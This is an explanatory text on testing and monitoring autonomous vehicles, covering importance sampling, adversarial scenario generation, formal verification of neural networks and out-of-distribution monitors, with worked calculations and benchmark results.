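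Researchers developed many of these methods on simple driving programs, so it was unclear whether they would work on commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulated test of a commercial system for automated trucks. A car merged into the truck's lane while artificial noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Two learning-based methods found rare failures, while randomly chosen runs found none. The researchers then summarised the failures using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. Engineers need this summary because hundreds of simulated collisions may have a single cause. The test covered only one scenario, but it is good evidence that these methods also work on systems that rarely fail.

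### Estimating how often failures happen

A search produces failures far more often than traffic does, so 50 collisions in 1,000 searched scenes don't mean that the taxi crashes 5% of the time. The simplest way to estimate the real frequency is to simulate randomly drawn traffic and count the failures. If a failure has probability p per run, the typical relative error after n runs is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

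To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative error of 10%, engineers need enough runs to expect 100 failures, which means 100 million runs. *Safe Start* (2026) points out that with far fewer runs, they would most likely see no failures and estimate the probability as zero. After 100,000 runs, they would have about a 90% chance of having seen none.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation, then correcting for this in the count. If P(x) is the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure:

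estimate = (1/n) · Σ (P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose the engineers make the one-in-a-million failure occur in 1% of runs and every failure has the same weight. That weight is 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 simulated failures count as one real failure. The engineers need about 100 failures for a relative error of 10%, which takes about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

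The saving depends on the weights being nearly equal. Suppose half the failures are collisions with cars that cut in, and half are collisions with pedestrians who step into the road. The engineers make cut-in collisions occur in 1% of runs but accidentally make pedestrian collisions rarer than in reality, at one in 100 million runs. A cut-in collision then has a weight of 0.00005 and a pedestrian collision a weight of 50. In 10,000 runs, the engineers will almost certainly see about 100 cut-in collisions and no pedestrian ones. Their estimate will be half the true value, but its apparent error will be only about 10%. In roughly one of every 10,000 such studies, a pedestrian collision will occur and make the estimate about 5,000 times too high.

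The estimate is still correct on average, but reducing its relative error to 10% would take 2.5 billion runs, 25 times as many as without importance sampling. If the simulation contained no pedestrians, the estimate would be wrong even on average.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same problem more generally, explaining that if the simulation covers the real failures poorly, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes inaccurate. Programs that learn where to sample are vulnerable to this because they learn from the failures they have already found. According to *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), one common family of methods can become unstable when sampling concentrates on a small part of the failure region. The paper proposes covering the region first, then fitting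 the sampling to it without ever letting the sampling become too narrow.

Long drives are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If each decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 decisions raise it by a factor of about 14,000. Slightly changing what every driver does at every moment can therefore make the estimate useless.

### Making simulated drivers dangerous at the right moment

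*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by changing very few decisions. The simulated drivers normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At a critical moment, the program picks the vehicle that most endangers the car under test, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose the probability that a driver cuts in is 0.001 in normal traffic, and the network raises it to 0.1. If the driver cuts in, the program multiplies the run's weight by 0.01. If not, it multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. The other vehicles still behave normally, so they don't affect the weight.

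The network learns from rewards. Before training on a drive, the program removes the moments when no manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles would noticeably change the chance of a crash. It identifies them by estimating whether a crash could happen within about a second. It then joins the remaining moments, so that a crash at the end of a drive affects the decisions that led to it. Feng and colleagues developed this method, called dense reinforcement learning, to overcome the curse of rarity.

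The researchers first tested this idea on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car under test and earned a reward for every crash it caused. Their program removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data and learned to cause crashes, for example by having three vehicles box in the car. The same kind of network made no progress when it trained on all the data.

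To measure a crash rate, the network also has to keep the weights small, so Feng and colleagues gave each crash a penalty that grows with its weight. If the network generates its own training data, it can avoid the penalty by never choosing a manoeuvre that leads to a heavily weighted crash. The tests would then miss those crashes and make the car look safer than it is, which happened when the researchers trained a network this way. They prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, so the network's choices could not keep crashes out of the data.

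The table shows how many tests were necessary to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
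| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the two-lane motorway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about one in six million tests to one in 300. Some 9,400 tests would have been enough if the weights had been equal. Because they varied, it took almost ten times as many, but that increase is small compared with the overall gain. The weighted results also matched those from normal traffic on crash types and impact speeds, within the precision of the tests.

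For the track tests, the researchers ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a real Lincoln on a 4-kilometre motorway loop and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's artificial town. The other traffic was virtual. A computer sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio and received the car's position in return. The driving software therefore received every virtual vehicle's position without having to detect it, so the tests could not reveal a perception failure.

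The claimed speed-up ranges from 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the largest gains come from track tests with simplified traffic. Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models there because, with realistic traffic, they expected to need around 10,000 laps even after the acceleration, which was too many for a university team. The thousandfold gain in the more realistic simulations is better evidence of what the method can do. The headline of the University of Michigan's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, also gives a factor of one thousand, but the text mentions a 99.99% cut in test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

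### Generating new scenarios

The vehicles in that study chose from two lane changes and 31 rates of acceleration. Newer generators produce whole paths, which allows more varied behaviour but makes it harder to tell whether a real driver would ever behave that way.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible traffic in many small steps. At each step, their program pushes a few vehicles towards a conflict with the car under test. It selects them by how often they come close to colliding with others, and a language model rejects candidates that couldn't plausibly interfere, such as parked cars out of the way. The program then minimises

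danger score + λ · departure from normal traffic

where a lower danger score means a more dangerous scene, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids unusual behaviour. It found 9.01% more collision failures than the strongest earlier methods on nuScenes, a public dataset, and up to 21.43% more on another called nuPlan. The penalty helps to exclude absurd behaviour, but it measures similarity to recordings that contain hardly any crashes. Like ADV-0, the program would therefore be unlikely to produce the towed pickup in Phoenix.

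*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes COSTER, a program that starts with a collision and works backwards. It chooses a moment when the speeds of nearby traffic are especially hard to predict, inserts a new vehicle touching the car under test, and works out how that vehicle could have got there. This guarantees a collision unless the car under test changes its behaviour, and it avoids forcing a distant vehicle into an unrealistic dash across three lanes. The best of COSTER's attempts to reconstruct real paths was off by 26 centimetres on average, compared with 42 for an earlier method. The comparison used recorded traffic, so it doesn't show whether the paths before a crash are equally realistic.

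*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier generators make other drivers too aggressive, and uses real crashes as a guide instead. The team selected some 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 surveillance videos, extracted the paths of 385 road users involved, and labelled what each had done. In 83 of the 117 manoeuvres they considered unsafe, the road user did nothing in particular, as when a cyclist failed to react. A generator that looks only for vehicles attacking the taxi will rarely produce this kind of crash. However, the sample is small and excludes crashes that nobody could have avoided.

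Both teams also used their scenes for training. COSTER's scenes reduced the collision rate by 31% on dangerous scenes from a Waymo dataset, and RCG's raised driving success by 9.2% on average across seven evaluation settings. These gains show the scenes are useful, but they are only indirect evidence that the scenes are realistic, since a network may also learn something from an attacker that would never appear on a real street.

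### World models and the limits of a simulator

Scenario generators usually produce the positions and movements of road users. A world model learns from recordings to predict how the surroundings will change after each action the car takes. Some world models also generate the camera images, which lets engineers test perception and planning together without building every street by hand.

The predictions become less reliable over time because the model bases each one on its own previous output. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists drift and hallucination over long periods among the main problems. If a van gradually disappears from the generated images and the taxi drives through the space where it was, a tester can't blame the taxi. Zeng and Dong also warn that more lifelike images don't necessarily make driving safer. Convincing images can show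 a cyclist braking faster than any bicycle could, and a planner trained on them would learn to keep the wrong distance.

All these searches cover only what their simulator can represent. Six groups of conditions describe a driving scene. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the road's shape and the movements of other vehicles, and left the weather for later work. The taxi's engineers could run a billion such tests without learning that the car drives into floodwater. A world model could in principle show a flooded road, but if its training recordings contain hardly any floods, its predictions about them are as uncertain as the taxi's own.

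### Proving a property for every input

If a search finds no collision, there may be none, or the program may have looked in the wrong place. Formal verification removes this doubt by considering every input in a region at once. The engineers define the region R and the set S of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that

f(x) is in S for every x in R

where f is the network. If the program finds an input that violates this, it has found a failure.

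Many networks are built from neurons that compute max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Such a neuron is off when y is negative and on when y is positive. Once a verification program fixes which neurons are on, the whole network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But there can be too many patterns of on and off neurons to check one by one. Each network in ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions, has only five inputs and 300 such neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns can't occur, and verification programs rule out large groups of them at once, but a camera network can have millions of neurons.

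A small example shows why programs have to consider separate cases at all. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2 and computes

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The engineers want to prove that the output is never negative. A fast method calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the calculated difference could be as low as −1, and the proof fails. But both neurons depend on the same x. If x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the output is x. If x is greater than 1, the output is exactly 1. The output is not negative in either case, so the property holds. Each further neuron that needs such a split can double the number of cases.

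In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) found the same growth when they applied model checking to neural networks. One of their examples was a small network that diagnoses heart disease, with noise added to four of its inputs. Their first program, FANNet, listed every combination of noise values. With three possible values per input, it produced 163 states and took about seven minutes. With 21 values, it produced 388,963 states and about 150 billion transitions, and took 24 hours. Their improved program, FANNet+, represents the noise with a symbol instead of listing its values, and merges states that have the same outcome. This left three states, and the same checks took 3 to 15 seconds.

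FANNet+ was up to 8,000 times faster and could handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters, including those of ACAS Xu. For large input regions, Naseer and colleagues also sample the inputs at regular intervals, but warn that this can miss rare violations. Another of their methods fixes some inputs at random values and checks all values of the rest, so a successful check doesn't rule out violations at other values of the fixed inputs.

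### Why "contains a pedestrian" is hard to specify

Even an infinitely fast computer could not prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can define region R, the set of images that contain a pedestrian. The engineers would have to write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on the millions of numbers that make up an image. If they could do that, they could use the condition as the detector instead of a network.

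Researchers therefore often prove robustness, which Naseer and colleagues define as the network giving the same answer when noise up to a certain size changes the input. The allowed noise is easy to specify, for example as "every pixel stays within two shades of its value in this photo of a cyclist". A proof then covers a huge number of images, but they all show the same cyclist in the same place. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), allowing every possible image instead always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture.

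The 2019 paper offers a partial solution, tested on a network from Audi that turns camera images into the next point and direction for a car to follow. The researchers trained a second, small network to decide whether the road in an image bends to the right. It takes its inputs from neurons close to the output of Audi's network, so the program has to verify only the last layers. The proof covers only the range of values these neurons took in the training data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, so the car has to check that the values stay in that range as it drives.

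In this way, the researchers proved that the network would never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it would never suggest driving straight on, and they suspect the network itself was the reason. The proof also doesn't cover images in which the small network fails to recognise a right-hand bend, so the overall guarantee is only statistical.

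For some properties, the method failed. When the researchers trained a small network to decide whether there was traffic in the next lane, it did little better than chance. Audi's network doesn't need this information for its output, so it had probably discarded it before the last layers. A detector does have to preserve information about pedestrians, but a small network trained to recognise them could miss the same pedestrians as the detector. The proof would then exclude the images that the engineers most need to check.

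### Dividing scenarios into safe and unsafe parts

Li and colleagues describe each scenario with numbers, which avoids the problem of defining images. Their program, QuantiVA, treats the driving system and the simulator together as a black box that turns those numbers into the smallest gap between the car and other road users. The researchers tested Interfuser, a driving system that ranked first in a public competition at the time, and required a gap of at least 0.2 metres. A scenario with a braking car ahead had twelve parameters. Eight described the weather and light, and the others included the braking car's speed and how hard it braked.

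QuantiVA first simulates at least 1,000 scenes and trains a small network to predict the gap from the parameters. It then draws new scenes at random and records the largest difference, λ, between the predicted and the simulated gap. Using λ, it tries to prove that the predicted gap minus λ is at least 0.2 metres everywhere in the region. The simulations took about 390 hours, but the proof took three seconds on average because the small network has only 100 neurons in its hidden layers.

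The proof applies fully to the small network but only statistically to Interfuser. To be 99.9% confident that the difference exceeds λ in at most 1% of cases, QuantiVA needs

(2/0.01) · (ln(1/0.001) + 1) ≈ 1,582

random scenes. If the proof fails, the program adds scenes and trains again. After six rounds it splits the region in half along the parameter with the most influence on the result, and can then split each half once more. Each part ends up with one of three labels:

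| Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|
| PAC-model safe | The proof succeeded for the small network, including the margin λ |
| PAC safe | The proof failed, but no simulated scene violated the limit |
| Unsafe | At least one simulated scene violated the limit |

In one version of the braking scenario, λ was 8.21 metres for the whole region, so the small network would have had to predict a gap of at least 8.41 metres everywhere. The proof failed, so QuantiVA split the region by the height of the sun. With a high sun, λ fell to 1.32 metres and the proof succeeded. With a low sun, λ was 9.74 metres, and a further split didn't help. There were no violations in the low-sun half, so it counted as PAC ("probably approximately correct") safe.

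The large λ led the researchers to a different fault. Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road because it had detected a red light far ahead, and these stops made the gap hard to predict. A search for collisions would have classified the stops as safe.

In a scenario with a crossing pedestrian, the program found violations in 591 of 2,933 scenes with little fog and in 144 of 2,933 with more. Li and colleagues suggest that Interfuser drives more cautiously in fog. When the program divided the foggy half by the amount of water on the road, it found 8 violations in the drier part and 227 in the wetter part. An engineer can use this breakdown to decide where to look for a cause or which conditions to exclude from the ODD. The counts aren't crash rates, because the program deliberately adds scenes where its predictions are poor or extreme.

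The guarantee is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests. Both safe labels allow violations in up to 1% of scenes, with parameters drawn evenly from the chosen ranges regardless of how often those values occur on the road. In the braking scenario, the car ahead travelled at only 2 to 2.5 metres per second (7 to 9 km/h). Lowering the limit from 1% to one in a million would take about 16 million random scenes, which at two minutes each would take 60 years to simulate one after another.

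### What each result establishes

Li and colleagues also ran their genetic algorithm for up to 14 days on each of four versions of the scenarios that QuantiVA had labelled safe. It found no violations in three of them. In the fourth, where the car followed a pedestrian, it found six among 3,150 scenes. This is consistent with the PAC safe label, which allows a violation rate of up to 1%. All six lay outside the part of the scenario that QuantiVA had labelled PAC-model safe.

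| Result | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds a collision | The simulated system can fail in this scene | Whether the scene is realistic, and how often it occurs |
| A search finds no collision | The program reached no failure in the time available | Whether it missed one |
| Random simulations show no collision | The failure rate is probably below a calculable limit | Whether real traffic has the same mix of scenes |
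| A proof succeeds for the network itself | No input in the region violates the property | Whether the region contains the inputs the car will meet, and whether the property is enough for safety |
| A proof succeeds for a small substitute network | The real system probably meets the limit in most of the region | Which scenes are the exceptions |

A collision found by search is the easiest of these results to check, because engineers can replay the scene in a better simulator or rebuild it on a test track. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. In one braking scenario, the genetic algorithm tried 4,140 scenes without a violation. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because it assumes independent random draws and the algorithm chose each generation based on the last. With independent draws, the same result would put the failure rate below about 0.07% with 95% confidence.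 The search may have concentrated on the most dangerous scenes, or it may have spent two weeks on harmless ones.

Proofs are most useful where engineers can describe the inputs with a few numbers. The taxi's engineers can't define every image of a cyclist, but they can define every combination of distance and speed at which the taxi has to brake. They could then prove that the braking function responds correctly to all of these combinations, provided that perception reports the cyclist.

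## Detect unfamiliar and out-of-scope inputs while driving

Engineers can test and formally verify a taxi only in the conditions they choose to examine, so the taxi also has to detect when it is outside those conditions on the road. Two monitors can help. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the taxi is in the conditions it was designed to operate in, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.

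### What each monitor misses

An ODD monitor measures the current conditions and compares them with the limits in the ODD. The taxi can use satellite positioning and a map to check that it is in its district, a clock and a light sensor to check for daylight, and a thermometer and a camera to check for snow. Engineers can verify and certify these checks because they are explicit rules (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). When the taxi is no longer within these limits, it has to start a fallback, such as moving to a minimal risk condition (*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, 2025).

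The rules need margins. At 50 km/h the taxi covers 14 metres a second, so an alarm at the district boundary comes too late to keep it inside. Planning every route within the district solves this, but snow can still start mid-trip. Some conditions are also hard to measure. For example, a rain sensor doesn't show how deep the water is on the road ahead.

Dario and colleagues had this problem with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records, so their ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. When the researchers added artificial fog, blur or noise to the images, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change. A taxi's ODD monitor could miss a smeared lens in the same way. It would also miss the electric scooter, because a scooter riding through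 the district in daylight violates none of the ODD's conditions.

An OOD monitor could detect the scooter but would probably miss the street just outside the district, which looks like the streets in the training data. In the runway dataset, 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the ODD. A monitor fitted to all of them would have classified the other 36% as familiar, so the researchers removed those images before training.

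An ODD can also come from the network's test results. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a program that learns a readable ODD from the conditions in which an object detector worked reliably, then monitors those conditions on the road. The resulting ODD reflects what the detector can do, but only for conditions recorded in the dataset.

### How OOD monitors compute a score

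An OOD monitor assigns a score to an image, or to each part of it, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often measure its quality by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses.

The cheapest scores use the network's own output. For each class k, such as pedestrian or cyclist, the network computes a number zₖ. The softmax function turns these numbers into confidences that add up to 1:

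pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A confidence monitor raises an alarm when the highest pₖ is low. It assumes that an unfamiliar object leaves the network undecided between classes. An energy monitor instead computes

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

and raises an alarm when E is high, which happens when all the outputs are low. Suppose one image produces outputs of 5, 2 and 1, and another produces 1, −2 and −3. The top confidence is 94% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. The energies are −5.1 and −1.1, so only the energy monitor registers the weaker response to the second image. In tests by Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, such scores added at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame.

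*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains why the assumption can fail. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars. A network may also have low confidence on a familiar input, such as a distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, even if it was trained on thousands of both.

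Other monitors look inside the network, usually at the features, which are the values in the last layer before the output. One common method computes the average features μ꜀ for each class c in the training data, and a matrix C that describes how the features usually vary together. For a new image with features h, the score is its squared distance from the nearest class:

score = min over c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

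With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 for pedestrians with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations above the average and scores 9. The calculation is fast because it needs only one average per class and one matrix. Comparing the image with stored training examples takes longer as the number of examples grows.

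Distance scores rely on unfamiliar objects producing unusual features, but training doesn't encourage a network to learn features that its own classes don't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by distance. The AUROC was 53.7%, hardly better than guessing, because the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. With larger networks, using only the most informative directions among the features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

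A third family uses a separate network called an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Engineers train the autoencoder only on normal images and assume that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021, in the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*). SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian-braking system, uses this method. The method can fail if a strange object is easy to rebuild, such as a plain grey box, or if a familiar one is difficult, such as a tree in full leaf. The car has to run a second network on every frame, but can run it in parallel with the detector.

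Engineers can also train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. If five networks each give a 50% probability that an object is a pedestrian, their agreement suggests that the image is ambiguous, which can happen with familiar objects. If they instead give 90%, 10%, 80%, 20% and 50%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, and they may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same images. Li and colleagues also argue that such methods still don't measure whether an input comes from a different population.

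Vision-language models can check the meaning of what a camera sees. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give matching images and texts similar numerical representations. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to unusual objects on the road. A monitor using CLIP can compare part of an image with phrases such as "a car" or "an empty road" and flag it if none of them fits. This depends on the model's training having covered the object and on engineers having chosen suitable phrases. A larger model could describe the whole scene and might recognise that a pickup is being towed backwards, but it may take longer to answer than the tenth of a second between frames. It is therefore better suited to hazards visible well ahead, such as roadworks, than to sudden ones, such as a child stepping into the road.

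Simple checks across frames can help too. Dario and colleagues list monitors that flag objects whose labels keep changing or that suddenly disappear. Uber's software switched its label for the woman in Tempe several times within a few seconds, which such a check could have flagged.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in a million is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. The probability that an alarm is true is

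(0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000019

or about one in 53,000. In a million frames, the monitor raises about 50,000 false alarms and on average 0.95 true ones. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds.

Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 frames would still leave each car with one about every 17 minutes. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have 108,000 false alarms a day. Even if the monitor still caught 95% of unfamiliar frames, only about one alarm in 106 would be true. In practice, a threshold strict enough to remove that many false alarms also misses more unfamiliar objects. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal frame in a million.

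The result depends on how common unfamiliar frames are. If they were as common as the unusual scenes in Waymo's logs (0.03%), about one in 176 of the original monitor's alarms would be true. That is 300 times better, but most drivers would still learn to ignore the alarms.

Requiring several alarms in a row helps less when false alarms, like missed pedestrians, tend to persist from one frame to the next. If false alarms were independent, the 5% monitor would raise three in a row only about once every 14 minutes. Suppose instead that each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in runs that last five frames on average, and because they still fill 5% of all frames, a run starts every ten seconds on average. Of these runs, 64% last at least three frames, so the car gets a false warning about every 16 seconds.

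Waiting for a third alarm also takes at least 0.2 seconds, during which a taxi at 50 km/h travels almost three metres. If the monitor misses the object in the middle frame, the count starts again. Engineers need to measure false alarms per hour on continuous recordings because they can't calculate them from the error rate on single images.

### Results on driving benchmarks

In 2021, Houben and colleagues found that researchers had tested out-of-distribution detection mainly on whole images and had done little work on finding unfamiliar objects within a scene. Several driving benchmarks now cover this task, and *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five. Three focus on animals, unusual vehicles and other objects outside the network's classes, and two focus on small obstacles such as boxes and debris.

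The benchmarks usually report the percentage of normal pixels a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports a ranking on RoadAnomaly, one of the five. The best method flagged 2.11% of normal pixels, while the paper's own method, which needs no extra training, flagged 61.55%. RoadAnomaly has 60 images, chosen because they contain strange objects, so it can't show how often a monitor would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

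Some tests also exclude everything outside the road. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) warns that this hides detections that would cause false alarms once a car processes the whole image. For example, a monitor could score well on the road surface while flagging unusual shopfronts beside the road.

For DriveOSS, a harder dataset, Yan and colleagues recorded 12,661 lidar frames on real roads in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather, and at night. The unfamiliar objects included ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. The team placed some on or beside the road and came across others during normal driving. None of the networks had trained on these objects, and the test routes differed from the dataset's training routes.

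| Network | Score | AUROC | Normal points flagged when catching 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | Confidence | 26.4% | 99.5% |
| P3Former | Energy | 37.9% | 99.8% |
| LCPS, lidar version | Confidence | 78.8% | 47.3% |
| LCPS, lidar version | Energy | 46.9% | 82.6% |
| Mask4Former3D | Confidence | 79.4% | 98.7% |
| Mask4Former3D | Energy | 70.8% | 98.2% |
| LIDO | Features | 91.7% | 32.7% |

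The best monitor, LIDO, still flagged about a third of all normal lidar points. With its threshold set on separate recordings, roughly 99% of the points it flagged on the test routes were normal. The false alarms overwrote correct labels, which reduced LIDO's score for recognising familiar classes from 41.0% to 23.0%. AUROC alone does not show how common false alarms are, since the confidence scores of LCPS and Mask4Former3D have almost the same AUROC, but one flags about half of the normal points and the other nearly all of them.

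The table also shows that a score that works with one network can fail with another. Confidence was worse than guessing with P3Former, which was usually more confident about unfamiliar points than about familiar ones. Adding cameras didn't reliably help. With cameras, Mask4Former3D became better at recognising familiar objects on normal routes, but the AUROC of its energy score fell by 23.5 percentage points.

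Speed was less of a problem for LIDO, which took 68 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, including normal object recognition, so it could keep up with ten frames a second. The version of LCPS with cameras took 180 milliseconds, which is too slow for that rate. Yan and colleagues tested each frame separately, so their results don't show how long false alarms last or how much it would help to wait for alarms in several frames in a row.

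Earlier work on much simpler images also found that a monitor's performance depends on the network. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tried to separate small photos of animals and vehicles from random noise using ODIN, a method that slightly alters each image before measuring confidence. When ODIN caught 95% of the noise images, it wrongly rejected 0.54% of normal photos with one network and 99.76% with another. Henriksson's thesis, *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (2020), reports that even small variations in a network can drastically change a monitor's performance. A team that retrains its detector therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

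### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because all of it shows familiar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no program that learns only from familiar examples can, in general, get ever closer to the best possible monitor as the number of examples grows and work for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs. If the same blurred shape could be a pedestrian or an unknown object, no monitor can always be right about it, and familiar examples don't show how often it is one or the other.

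Even without overlap, there may be no solution. Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, a common type, a program can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a one-megapixel camera can produce so many that the theorem is of little practical help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that OOD detection remains impossible to learn in general, even with any kind of monitor and as many examples as needed. Any finite set of examples fits many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, training images that only show pedestrians on foot don't establish whether someone on a scooter is an unusual pedestrian or something new.

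The problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none is that close, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works, but the number of training examples needed may have no fixed limit unless the familiar inputs lie within a bounded region. Even then, the curse of dimensionality can make the number impractically large.

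These theorems rule out a guarantee for all possible unfamiliar inputs, but a taxi's monitor may still work because real unfamiliar inputs may be easier to separate from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A cow on a motorway may meet that condition, but a scooter rider who looks like a pedestrian probably does not. Engineers can't check how large the difference is in advance, since they would need examples of objects they have never seen.

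An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the two on the harder sets. The researchers conclude that no monitor using those features could do so. That is somewhat too strong, because their classifier could draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. However, a real monitor would have to find that curved boundary without any unfamiliar examples.

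### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD monitor would not detect every mistake. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after they were brightened. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images of each kind and rejects all the brightened images and no others. It rejects 804 correct answers along with 196 wrong ones, and accepts 63 wrong answers on ordinary images. Its AUROC for detecting brightened images is 100%, but about four out of five alarms are unnecessary and it misses about a quarter of the errors.

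It is also unclear whether the brightened images should count as unfamiliar, since brightness changes gradually. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by whether they reject the network's wrong answers, which engineers can check on any labelled image. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same approach and notes that even the training data usually contains images the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that removing those images before fitting the monitor made it better at detecting errors.

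Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors in this way. The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Besides the ODD monitor, they used an OOD monitor that flagged extreme values of brightness, colour saturation and two measures of image detail. A third monitor flagged unusual features inside the detector.

| Monitor | Images with errors rejected | Correctly handled images rejected | Share of alarms with an error |
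|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of all test images. Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. A randomly rejected image would be an error 20% of the time, so the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. This matters less for the ODD monitor, because leaving the ODD is a reason for an alarm even if the detector is still right.

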